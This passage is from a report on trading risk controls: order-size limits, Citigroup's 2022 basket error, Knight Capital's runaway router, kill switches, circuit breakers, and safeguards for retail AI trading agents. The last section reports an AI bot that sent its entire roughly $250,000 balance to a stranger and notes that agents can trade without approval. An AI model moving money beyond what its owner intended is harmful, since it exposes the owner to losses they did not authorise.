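| 100,000 | 5% | 130 | 50% | 99% |
| 200,000 | 10% | 20 | 25% | 94% |
| 600,000 | 30% | 2 | 4% | 69% |
| 1,900,000 | 95% | 0 | 0.2% | 27% |

Even the strictest of these limits misses half of the orders mistakenly entered at ten times their intended size, because ten times a small order is still an ordinary size for this desk. The errors it misses are the least expensive ones.

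To choose between the rows, the desk needs to compare their costs. We assume that it makes four tenfold errors and one hundredfold error a year, and that refusing a good order costs 0.03% of the order's value on average, mainly because the price moves while someone arranges the order's release.

Lowering the limit from 600,000 shares to 200,000 blocks 18 more good orders a year, worth about $15 million each, at a total cost of $81,000. It also blocks about one more bad order a year, which saves around $300,000 if getting out of a position of that size costs 2%. Lowering the limit again, to 100,000 shares, blocks another 110 good orders a year, worth about $7 million each, at a total cost of $231,000. It also blocks about one more bad order a year, but a smaller one, which saves only about $70,000 if getting out of the position costs 1%. On these figures, the hard block belongs near 200,000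 shares.

A soft block, which warns the trader, suits orders of 100,000 to 200,000 shares. A warning delays a good order by a few seconds instead of a few minutes, so catching one mistake may justify 110 unnecessary warnings a year. But with that many false warnings for each true one, the trader may well stop reading them.

The limit of 200,000 shares is both 10% of daily volume and 20 times the desk's median order. For other stocks these two figures will differ, and the desk should use the lower one. If a stock trades 50 million shares a day, 10% is 5 million, which would let almost any typing error through, so the limit should be 20 times the median order, or 200,000. If a stock trades only 40,000 shares a day, 200,000 is five days' trading, so the limit should be 10% of daily volume, or 4,000.

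Order records contain few crises. They also underrepresent the large but legitimate orders placed on unusual days, such as when an index changes its members and all the funds that track it have to trade.

Citigroup mishandled a large client order in May 2018. According to the PRA, the client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares of one company from another bank to Citigroup, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the closing price. The order was genuine, although 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume. The exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares with no price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and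 Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

Every limit in the table would also have blocked that order. The exchange's limit worked as intended, but blocking one half of a linked trade can leave the firm worse off than letting both halves through. The people who release blocked orders therefore need to see which orders are part of the same trade.

### How Citigroup's limits let the basket through

Citigroup had soft and hard blocks in place on 2 May 2022, when its trader tried to sell US$58 million of European shares but created a basket worth US$444 billion. A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world stock index, and the trader wanted to hedge part of the risk. The tool that usually helped build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in the order management system.

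A failed data feed hid the error. After typing 58 million into the field for index units, the trader checked another field that should have shown the basket's value. The system calculated that value by multiplying the units by the index's previous closing price, but it could not get the price and used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which the trader took as confirmation. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. When a system cannot find a price, it should not calculate a value, and any value limit that depends on the price should block the order.

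The FCA lists the limits that applied that morning and the changes that Citigroup made within two weeks.

| What the limit measured | Soft block on 2 May | Hard block on 2 May | Hard block afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value of the basket | $100 million | None | $4 billion |
| Value of the order in one stock | $50 million | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Order in one stock as a share of average daily volume | 30% | None for orders sent to algorithms | 95% |

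The limit of $2 billion per order was far too high for this desk. The basket was about 7,650 times too large, but its average order was only $1.27 billion, so most of the orders passed. The later limit of $250 million is much better, but 349 orders just below it would still total $87 billion. Only a limit on the whole basket directly controls the combined size of the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and the FCA found that the same hard block in London would have stopped every order. The block at 95% of daily volume, which the firm already applied to orders that bypassed its algorithms, would also have stopped them all.

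The new limits would still miss a more ordinary mistake. If a trader entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would be well under $4 billion and the average order would be about $1.7 million, so the main obstacle would be a soft block.

The regulators give two figures for the amount blocked, and both are correct. The $248 billion covers only the 58 orders that hard blocks stopped in the order management system. The $255 billion in a press release from the FCA (2024) also includes seven orders that the algorithmic trading system rejected. Blocking this last $7 billion was partly luck, because the system rejected the seven orders over missing data and bank holiday market closures, not their size. The PRA counts 65 hard-block warnings for the 58 orders, presumably because some orders broke both the value limit and a separate limit of 200 million shares.

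A control inside the algorithmic system was also too loose. It suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had widened that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and then did not review it for more than two years. Widening it may have been reasonable, since the old limit would have kept stopping good orders, but such a change needs an expiry date. On the day, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Most of the 242 suspensions came from limits on the rate of messages.

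Monitoring staff had several chances to intervene. Within six seconds, the system produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The desk covering that morning did not normally watch the firm's internal orders. While European share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions and searched newswires for an explanation, without realising that Citigroup was the cause. One position on the team that usually monitored those orders had been vacant for a year. A second team, responsible for spotting disorderly markets, used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have received.

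The trader found the mistake almost by chance at 09:07, while checking a colleague's booking in a risk system. The trader expected a long position of $1.075 billion but found a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the basket took several attempts. An index of European stocks outside Britain had dropped just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

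The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, £61.6 million in all. The PRA's case covered four years of weak controls, including the earlier incidents. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

### Why a warning that a trader can dismiss is weak human review

Citigroup's pop-up required a person to decide whether to cancel the basket before any of it reached the market. This was the ideal time for a human review, but the reviewer was the person who had made the mistake and had just seen a false figure indicating that everything was fine.

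The window made the warnings harder to review. The most useful of the 711, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom, far below the 18 visible lines. Because a price was missing, it showed only that the total could not be found. The trader's only options were to override every soft warning at once or cancel all 349 orders.

Habit probably played a part too. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk dismissed a warning that a basket would go out with price limits attached. The warning was correct, because a software update had added the limits by mistake, but the resulting loss was minor. The trader explained that such pop-ups appeared frequently. Earlier that year, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders in the region were overriding soft blocks appropriately, so the firm was unlikely to notice that its warnings had become routine.

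The Citigroup trader approved the order even though the final confirmation window clearly showed a total of about $196 billion. A better-designed window may not have helped, because somebody who is sure of the answer may not read it.

ESMA's idea of making traders enter details again works better if the computer compares the entries. If the system had asked for the intended value in dollars, the trader would have typed 58 million. The system could have compared that with the $196 billion order and refused it, without relying on anyone to notice the difference. This works for slips, where the trader intends the right order but enters the wrong one. It does not help when the trader means to send a reckless order, or when a program generates the order and would repeat its own figure.

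Those cases need a second person who did not create the order, as Article 15 requires for the release of blocked orders. At its limit of 200,000 shares, the desk in the worked example would need about 20 such releases a year. A risk manager could examine that many properly by asking the trader or customer what each order is for, but nobody could properly examine 711 warnings in one window.

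## Stopping a trading system that is already going wrong

Some bad orders get past every pre-trade control, either because each one looks normal or because a control has failed without anyone noticing, as Citigroup's duplicate check did. After that, the loss depends mostly on how long the program keeps running. Knight Capital's router ran for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, and the SEC's order against the firm explains why nothing stopped it sooner.

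### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter of traded shares to determine when a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's program. The change broke Power Peg, but nobody tested it afterwards.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, starting on 1 August. The new code reused Power Peg's "flag", a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which function handles it. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed that one of the eight servers still had only the old code. From then on, an order marked "yes" started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

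The first warnings came at about 8:01, when flagged orders for early trading began to trigger automatic emails to Knight's staff. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. The firm had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They were the day's best opportunity for human review, because staff had almost 90 minutes to read one before the market opened.

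Once the market opened, Power Peg kept sending child orders for each of the 212 customer orders it handled. This produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, about 19,000 per customer order. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

The unwanted shares went into the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, meaning its long and short positions added together, but Knight had not connected this limit to any control that could stop orders. The firm's monitor produced no automatic alerts, so it helped only if someone was watching it. The senior staff who saw the positions growing could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account mixed positions from several sources.

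Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so the router stayed connected to the market while they searched for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the previous version, which is often a sensible response to a failed update, but that version was Power Peg, and flagged orders now triggered it on those servers too.

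Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm knew how to build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their loss limits. In October 2011, a desk had accidentally quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that desk's system to stop quoting after any trade, but it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders.

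### Why the first stop has to be automatic

Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in about 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At this average rate, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. The rate was probably lower at first, because Power Peg was running on only one server until the failed repair. Even at an eighth of the average rate, the account would have passed the limit in under seven seconds, before anyone could have worked out what was happening.

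The table shows how much Knight would have lost after different delays at the average rate, if it had always lost the same 7% of the value of its positions. The losses in the upper rows are probably too high, since a small position is easier to sell without moving the price.

| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Loss at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 5 seconds | $12 million | $860,000 |
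| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $52 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

A firm can rely on a person to stop a trading program only if it can afford the losses that occur while that person responds. Suppose a firm could bear a loss of $1 million, its staff take two minutes to respond, and the program's positions lose 7% of their value. Staff could then be the main defence only against programs that build positions at less than about $120,000 a second, and faster programs would need an automatic stop that acts first.

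### Stops that a machine should trigger

The most direct control compares the orders that leave a router with those that entered it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, a program adds up the child orders that have traded or are still open, and blocks any new one that would take the total above 1,000. The SEC found that Knight had no such control. One would have stopped Knight's router at the first surplus child order. The count has to happen outside the router, because the router's own count failed at Knight.

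A firm should also compare its own records with the exchange's. Many exchanges send a "drop copy", a nearly immediate report of everything the firm has traded there. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, FIA, recommends continuously matching this report against the firm's own trade notices. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires real-time comparison wherever exchanges and brokers supply the information in real time. A person usually has to find the cause of a mismatch that the software detects. Small mismatches can wait for that person, but a large or fast-growing one should stop the strategy automatically. Knight's 33 Account was in effect a list of mismatches, so connecting its $2 million limit to the router would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

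A position limit halts a strategy when its holdings become too large, and a loss limit halts it when it has lost a set amount of money. Both can work without a person, but a loss limit may react too late to a runaway program. Suppose a program buys a million shares by mistake and pushes the price from $50 to $52. The firm paid $51 a share on average, so its records show a profit of $1 million at the latest price. The loss appears only when the buying stops and the price falls back. A position limit would have stopped the program long before then. Loss limits are better at catching a strategy that makes bad trades in normal amounts.

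Brokers also set loss limits for their customers, and people have more of a role in applying these. FIA recommends alerts as a customer approaches the limit, so that the broker and customer can discuss what to do before the customer reaches it. Such alerts are reasonable for a fund that loses money over an afternoon, but they would not have helped with Knight's router.

### Alerts, kill switches and the exchange's own powers

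In real-time monitoring, a machine raises the alert and a person decides how to respond. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires firms to generate alerts within five seconds of the event, but requires a response only "as soon as possible". At Knight's average rate, the firm would have built up $12 million of unwanted positions by the time the alert appeared, and another $296 million if someone then took two minutes to act. Monitoring is more useful for slower faults, such as a program that keeps selling at slightly too low a price.

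Article 16 also requires two sets of people to monitor trading: the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to the trader. ESMA adds that the head of the trader's desk does not count as independent, and that an IT department lacks the powers to challenge a trader. Knight relied mainly on its technology team during the incident.

If an alert turns out to be serious, staff can use the kill switch. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all of the exchanges where it trades. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, which lets it stop one program without stopping the others. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, while the faulty router normally accounted for roughly 1%. A firm-wide stop would have stopped the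 faulty orders, but also much trading that was working normally.

The sources disagree about who should trigger a kill switch. FIA describes it as a last resort that depends on human judgement, and suggests it may be redundant if every firm, broker and exchange has adequate pre-trade controls. The PRA (2018) expects firms to have both manual and automated kill switches. The PRA's position is more convincing, because Knight and Citigroup both believed their controls were adequate. A good compromise is to let machines stop single programs and let people decide whether to stop all of the firm's trading, unless the firm's total exposure passes its capital threshold, in which case that stop would also be automatic.

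A kill switch is useless if the cancellations cannot reach the exchange. FIA therefore wants exchanges to offer a separate channel through which firms can see and cancel their orders. If the firm's whole network fails, that channel may fail too, and the last mechanical safeguard is "cancel-on-disconnect", in which the exchange automatically cancels a connection's open orders when the connection drops. FIA says this service should be optional because it can add to a firm's risk, for example by removing a hedge when the firm has no way to replace it.

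Exchanges can also cut off a member. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to suspend a firm or a single trader, on their own initiative or at the request of the firm, its clearing member (the firm that settles its trades) or the regulator. They must also have their own kill switch to use after a suspension, when a firm cannot delete its own orders, or when the market contains erroneous duplicate orders. The regulation does not specify whether a person must make these decisions, but suspending a member takes judgement, so exchange staff probably make most of them. Exchanges can therefore act as a backstop when a firm has not noticed the problem or cannot act.

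Circuit breakers, by contrast, are mostly automatic. According to FIA, the shortest pauses respond to price moves within a few seconds and last about as long, while longer ones respond to bigger moves and last for minutes. Because they depend on price, they are a poor defence against a fault like Knight's, which spread trades over 154 stocks and moved most of their prices by less than 10%.

### What a stop costs

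A kill switch cancels orders but does not undo trades already made. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to close $6.65 billion of positions. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for this by having another way to manage their open orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A program that built a position by mistake can't be trusted to close it, so the firm needs a separate route to the exchange and someone who knows how to use it.

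Cancelling every order also removes the ones that protect the firm. Suppose a fund owns 100,000 shares at $50 and has an order waiting to sell them if the price falls to $48. A kill switch cancels that order along with the faulty ones. If the price then drops to $44, the fund loses $600,000 instead of about $200,000. Cancelling hedges causes the same kind of harm, as in the earlier example of the firm that lost its futures sale.

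FIA mentions one remedy, a kill switch that still allows orders that reduce risk. This works only if the firm's records of its positions are right. If they show 100,000 shares that the firm has already sold, an order to sell them will create a short position of 100,000 shares. It is safer to take the position from the exchange's report and block any order larger than that position.

Stopping a trading system can also harm people outside the firm. Some trading firms continuously offer to buy and sell, and other traders rely on those offers. When one of these firms stops, the gap between the best buying and selling prices (the spread) tends to widen, especially in small companies' shares that few others trade. The firm may also fail to meet its contractual obligations, which the PRA lists among the risks that firms should plan for.

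Stopping a system is worthwhile if the fault is real, but some stops are false alarms. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many a loss limit would cause. Suppose a healthy strategy makes nothing on average, and its daily result has a standard deviation of $100,000, so it ends within $100,000 of zero on about two days in three. If the results follow a normal distribution, it ends the day with a loss of more than $300,000 on 0.135% of days. It reaches that loss at some point on about twice as many days, 0.27%, because about half of the days that reach the limit end with a smaller loss. With 250 trading days a year, a $300,000 limit would stop the healthy strategy about once every 18 months. A $200,000 limit would stop it about 11 times a year.

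In a crisis, the standard deviation might rise to $300,000, and the $300,000 limit would then stop the healthy strategy on about one day in three. Real results also include more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. A firm could raise the limit on turbulent days, but the increase should expire automatically so that the firm doesn't forget it the way Citigroup forgot its price control.

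### Do circuit breakers calm a market or start a rush?

A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, including traders whose systems are working properly. Supporters argue that a pause gives people time to absorb news and buyers time to arrive. The main objection is the "magnet effect". Suppose the market is down 6%, a halt begins at 7%, and an investor needs to sell today. She may sell immediately for fear of being unable to sell later, and if enough people do the same, they cause the halt. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) studies a related rule that caps a stock's daily price move. It describes the same fear of getting stuck and calls the evidence on such limits controversial.

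In the US, the market-wide circuit breaker follows the S&P 500, an index of large companies. A fall of 7% from the previous close halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The market reached the 7% level on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. A working group of exchanges, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, examined all four halts in its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Computers halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds on time. But at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, staff stopped trading manually after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days.

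The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices moved less wildly after trading resumed, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Both bodies represent exchanges, which run the circuit breakers, but not all their findings were favorable. Investment Executive, a newspaper for financial advisers, reported that the WFE also found wider spreads after the halts.

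*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares how an affected group and a comparison group change over the same period. It found that volatility and spreads rose immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose and people bought more of the worst-hit stocks. These results are compatible with the working group's if trading is volatile in the first minutes after a halt and calmer for the rest of the day.

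The evidence on the magnet effect is more divided. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply as prices approach the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supported these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, the circuit breaker also generally lowers prices in the model. By contrast, the WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts in March 2020.

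The working group saw no sign of a magnet effect, a rush to sell before a halt, at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. These cases show that the index can come close to a threshold without reaching it, but not whether people sold faster because a halt was close. The group also argued that 7% in particular could not have attracted the market, because prices fell further after the halts. This argument is weak because the 7% halt can happen only once a day, so the reason to rush disappears afterwards.

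The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls in March 2020 did speed up near the threshold for a halt, but cautioned that it is hard to know what would have happened without a circuit breaker. Bad news alone could produce the same pattern. The halt on 16 March began one second after the market opened, which left almost no time for a rush to sell in the stock market itself. Four halts in ten days are too few to show whether the circuit breaker made the falls faster.

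Circuit breakers have the worst results when they can close the market for the rest of the day soon after a first halt. China's market-wide circuit breaker, which paused trading at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%, triggered on 4 and 7 January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. In October 1997, the US market similarly paused after a fall of about 4.5%, dropped again within half an hour of reopening, and closed early at about 7%. The industry then decided that the triggers were too low and too close together.

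The prospect of a market-wide halt can also make traders rush more strongly towards other limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of triggering a halt.

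Short, widely spaced halts therefore seem a reasonable protection against panic, though they temporarily make trading more expensive. The 20% trigger in the US is harder to judge because it has never been reached, and closing the market for the day would give people the strongest reason to sell early.

### Who may stop the system, and who may restart it

A trading program should be easy to stop and hard to restart, because a needless stop usually has a limited cost, while restarting with the fault still present leads to further losses. One person should be able to stop a program without asking permission, and the firm should not punish anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith. The PRA expects a person to restart trading even after an automatic stop, and expects the firm to name the people with authority to do so. The trader should not be able to authorize a restart alone, because the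 trader loses money every minute the program is off.

A firm could use the following procedure as a starting point.

| Sign of trouble | Who or what stops trading | What stops | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child orders exceed the parent order | Machine, immediately | The router | Risk control, after IT has found and fixed the fault |
| A strategy reaches its position or loss limit | Machine, immediately | The strategy | Risk control, after the trader has explained the position |
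| The firm's records differ from the exchange's | Machine if the gap is large, otherwise monitoring staff | The strategy or connection involved | Risk control, once the records match |
| Nobody can explain an alert within one minute | The trader or monitoring staff, alone | The algorithm | Risk control and the trader together |
| Unwanted positions are growing and nobody knows the source | The senior risk manager on duty, or a machine at the firm's capital threshold | All trading except orders that reduce risk | The head of risk and a senior executive |

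The one-minute deadline is for programs that trade slowly enough that the firm can safely wait that long. FIA says that if a broker stops a customer's trading, the customer should not be able to reverse the decision. ESMA expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

Before a restart, the firm must find out what caused the fault, what it now owns, and whether any old orders are still open. At Knight, staff changed the software while it was still trading, so they risked the firm's money to test their theory about the cause. They should have disconnected the router first and then tried the repair on a test system. Even after a successful test, it is sensible to restart on one server with a very low position limit and raise the limit in steps.

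These rules help only if the named people are available. RTS 6 requires firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. The PRA also expects firms to check how quickly their kill switches work. If a drill takes 30 seconds between the decision to stop and the last cancelled order, a router as fast as Knight's could add another $74 million of positions in that time, so the firm should set its automatic limits to allow for the delay.

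## Letting an AI agent trade: what to cap and when to require approval

A trading firm has risk managers, monitoring staff and an IT team to limit its programs and stop them when they go wrong. In 2026, several American brokers and crypto platforms began letting ordinary customers have an AI agent trade in their accounts. These customers have to do those jobs themselves, usually while busy with something else. The broker's pre-trade controls still apply, but they mostly stop orders that look like errors or that the customer cannot pay for, so a foolish purchase that the customer can afford will go through.

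### What Robinhood's agents can do

On 27 May, Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, opened its trading system to outside AI agents (Robinhood, 2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model operate other software. The customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT and instructs it in plain language, for example to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day. On 29 September, Robinhood announced a simpler version inside its own app (Robinhood, 2026). It runs on a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

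About 200,000 customers have opened accounts for agents, and these accounts have traded more than $1.6 billion, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million transactions a day, but this seems to be a misreading. Robinhood's figure is for how often agents use its tools, including one for looking up prices.

Robinhood's main safeguard is a separate account. The agent can trade only with the money the customer puts there. However, Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that an outside agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's other Robinhood accounts. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. The app notifies them after each trade, and they can disconnect the agent with one tap.

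Customers must approve each trade by Robinhood's in-app agent unless they turn off the approval setting. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out this setting for outside agents. Without it, customers depend on the agent to ask for approval. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that previews an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order, but nothing in the list requires an agent to preview an order before placing it. Robinhood also warns that an agent told not to ask for approval can trade without it.

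Robinhood first allowed agents to trade only stocks. According to Finder's review, they can now also trade options and crypto, but not futures or event contracts (bets on whether something will happen). The customer accepts all the risk of the agent's trades. Robinhood says on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

### How the other platforms differ

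Coinbase, the crypto exchange, has the most clearly specified limits. The customer can cap the value of a single order and the total value of orders in the past 24 hours, but neither cap applies unless the customer sets it. Coinbase checks both caps on its own servers, so neither the agent nor anything in its instructions can change them. Agents cannot withdraw money, except to make payments of up to about $5 each for data. The service launched on 11 June without the caps, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported then that Coinbase would add them soon.

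Webull, another broker, sets default caps of $10,000 and 1,000 units per order in the version of its software that customers run on their own computers. Customers can also restrict the agent to a list of stocks. These controls are sensible, but an agent with permission to edit files on that computer might be able to change the settings. Webull also hosts a version itself, and its Singapore documentation says customers choose which accounts and functions the agent can use.

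Public, an investing app, asks for approval once. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, its AI turns the customer's instructions into recurring or conditional transactions, which the customer reviews on a confirmation screen. After that, Public trades without warning the customer or waiting for a reply, and it cannot reverse a trade once executed. In its launch announcement, carried in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, Public promises that the agent only does what the customer tells it to do. That is true only if the AI interpreted the instructions correctly, so the customer needs to read the confirmation screen carefully.

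SoFi gives AI a less direct role in trading. Its Composer service uses AI to help write a strategy as fixed rules, which ordinary software then follows. The customer can read the rules and test them on past prices before switching them on. This makes surprises less likely, but a rule that did well on past prices can still lose money.

| Platform | What agents can trade | Limits on amounts | Approval of each trade |
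|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Stocks, options, crypto | Separate account, limit on trade size | On by default in the app, still rolling out for outside agents |
| Coinbase | Crypto, futures, US stocks | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours | Depends on the AI app |
| Public | Stocks, options, crypto, government and corporate bonds | Set by the customer's instructions | Only when the customer activates the agent |
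| Webull | Stocks, options, futures, event contracts and others | Default caps per order in the version that customers run | Left to the customer |

The assets in the table come from Coinbase's documentation, Finder (for Robinhood and Webull) and AI News (for Public). Letting an agent trade more types of assets can weaken a safeguard. For example, Coinbase lets customers confine an agent to a separate portfolio only for ordinary crypto trades. An agent that trades US futures has to use the customer's default portfolio, although futures can lose money much faster than ordinary crypto trades.

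### What each limit does for a $5,000 account

Suppose an owner puts $5,000 into an agent's account, caps each purchase at $500, and sets a daily loss limit of $250, at which the agent must stop buying. The table shows the loss from three kinds of mistake as the owner adds each limit. A round trip means buying something and then selling it, and here each one loses 1% to fees, the spread and poor choices.

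| What goes wrong | Separate account only | With the $500 cap | With the cap and the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent puts all it can into one purchase, which becomes worthless at once | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| The agent makes 144 round trips in a day, as large as it can | $3,800 | $720 | $250 |
| The agent owns $500 of each of four bank stocks, which open 30% lower the next day | $600 | $600 | $600 |

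The separate account caps the total loss at $5,000, as long as the owner does not add money and the agent cannot borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which employees accepted before testing the in-app agent, warned that an account trading with borrowed money can lose more than the deposit. Customers' terms may differ, but borrowing exposes them to the same risk.

A cap on each trade helps most with a single large mistake and does little about many small ones. The agent in the second row makes a round trip every ten minutes, which is plausible for crypto because the market never closes. The employee agreement allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. With only the $500 cap, this agent would lose about $4,800 in a week, even though no individual trade would look alarming.

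The daily loss limit stops the same agent after 50 round trips. But if the agent restarts automatically every morning, it can still lose the whole $5,000 in 20 days. The owner should have to restart it by hand, as a risk manager would at a trading firm.

In the third row, the loss limit fails because of a price gap. The four stocks are worth $2,000, so the owner would reach the $250 limit if they fell by 12.5%. But they close at one price and open 30% lower, with no chance to sell in between. The loss is $600, which is $350 over the limit. Limiting how much the agent can hold overnight is the only reliable protection:

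largest overnight position = loss limit / largest gap to plan for

For a 30% gap, this gives $250 / 0.30, or about $830. An option the agent has bought can lose all its value overnight, so the most it could hold in options is $250. These limits leave most of the account in cash. That may be fine for an agent that trades all day, but it would defeat the purpose of a long-term investment account.

A loss limit also stops agents that are doing nothing wrong. If the $5,000 is in crypto and its daily result has a standard deviation of 4%, or $200, then under the simple model used earlier for trading firms, the account will reach a $250 loss on about one day in five. With a standard deviation of 1%, which is more typical of a broad mix of stocks, the account would almost never lose that much in a day. A $250 limit is therefore reasonable for the stock portfolio but much too tight for the crypto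 one.

Coinbase's 24-hour cap limits the value of orders rather than losses. A cap of $2,000 would allow the fast-trading agent at most four $500 purchases a day, so it would lose about $20 instead of $720. It would also block the fifth purchase of a sensible plan. The cap could be dangerous if it stopped the agent from selling a falling investment. Coinbase reduces that risk by exempting orders that close a position and stop-loss orders attached to an earlier order. If Coinbase cannot work out the value of an order subject to a cap, it refuses the order, as Citigroup's system should have done when it was missing a price.

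Webull's default cap of $10,000 would do nothing here, because it is twice the size of the account. An owner should instead set a cap as a share of the money at risk.

Notifications come after the trade, so they only shorten the time until the owner notices a problem. If the owner checks the phone two hours late, the fast-trading agent has time to make 12 more round trips and lose another $60. Under the employee agreement, pausing or disabling the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. After disconnecting an agent, the owner should therefore look for open orders and cancel them by hand, then decide what to do with the investments it bought.

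### What happened when models handled money

On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account. The bot had been running for less than three days. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built it, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

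Finder argues that the safeguards on the retail platforms would not have stopped the transfer, because the bot was not a customer of any of them and nobody had time to react. This is right about notifications and disconnection, but a cap works without anyone reacting. If the bot's crypto wallet had refused any transfer above $500, the mistake would have cost at most $500. Coinbase's ban on withdrawals would have blocked the transfer. An instruction to avoid mistakes cannot replace either limit, because it relies on the same model that makes the mistakes.

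Individual traders' trials of AI agents give only a rough idea of how the agents perform. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer, spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude his approach to risk, entry signals and position size. He then gave it $100,000 in a simulated account.

In its first week, the agent avoided chasing a jump in Nvidia's share price, which Nesler estimated would have cost him $10,000, but it lost money on a string of speculative trades. It kept shifting towards large, stable companies, and he repeatedly pushed it to take more risk. After that, its portfolio gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 rose about 4.5%. During that period, the portfolio fell by as much as 22% from a previous high.

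One month of trading by one agent cannot show whether it had any skill, and a simulation leaves out the effect of the agent's own orders on the price. The 22% fall is more informative because it shows how large a drop an owner would have had to tolerate, about $1,100 in a $5,000 account. A limit set at a 10% fall would have stopped the agent. This might have saved money or locked in a loss just before a recovery, depending on when the fall came.

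Nesler also let an agent bet about $30 of real money on Kalshi, a market for event contracts. The agent did badly on sports and won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin, but it eventually lost everything. An agent can win most of its bets and still lose money if it pays too much for them. If a contract costs 70 cents and pays $1, winning 60% of the time loses an average of 10 cents per contract. An owner who judges an agent by how often it is right could leave a losing agent running. The limit that worked here was keeping the money in a separate pot, which capped the loss at about $30.

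Nesler did not set out to test limits, and a trial with one agent cannot show whether many agents would trade alike.

### Should the owner have to approve every trade?

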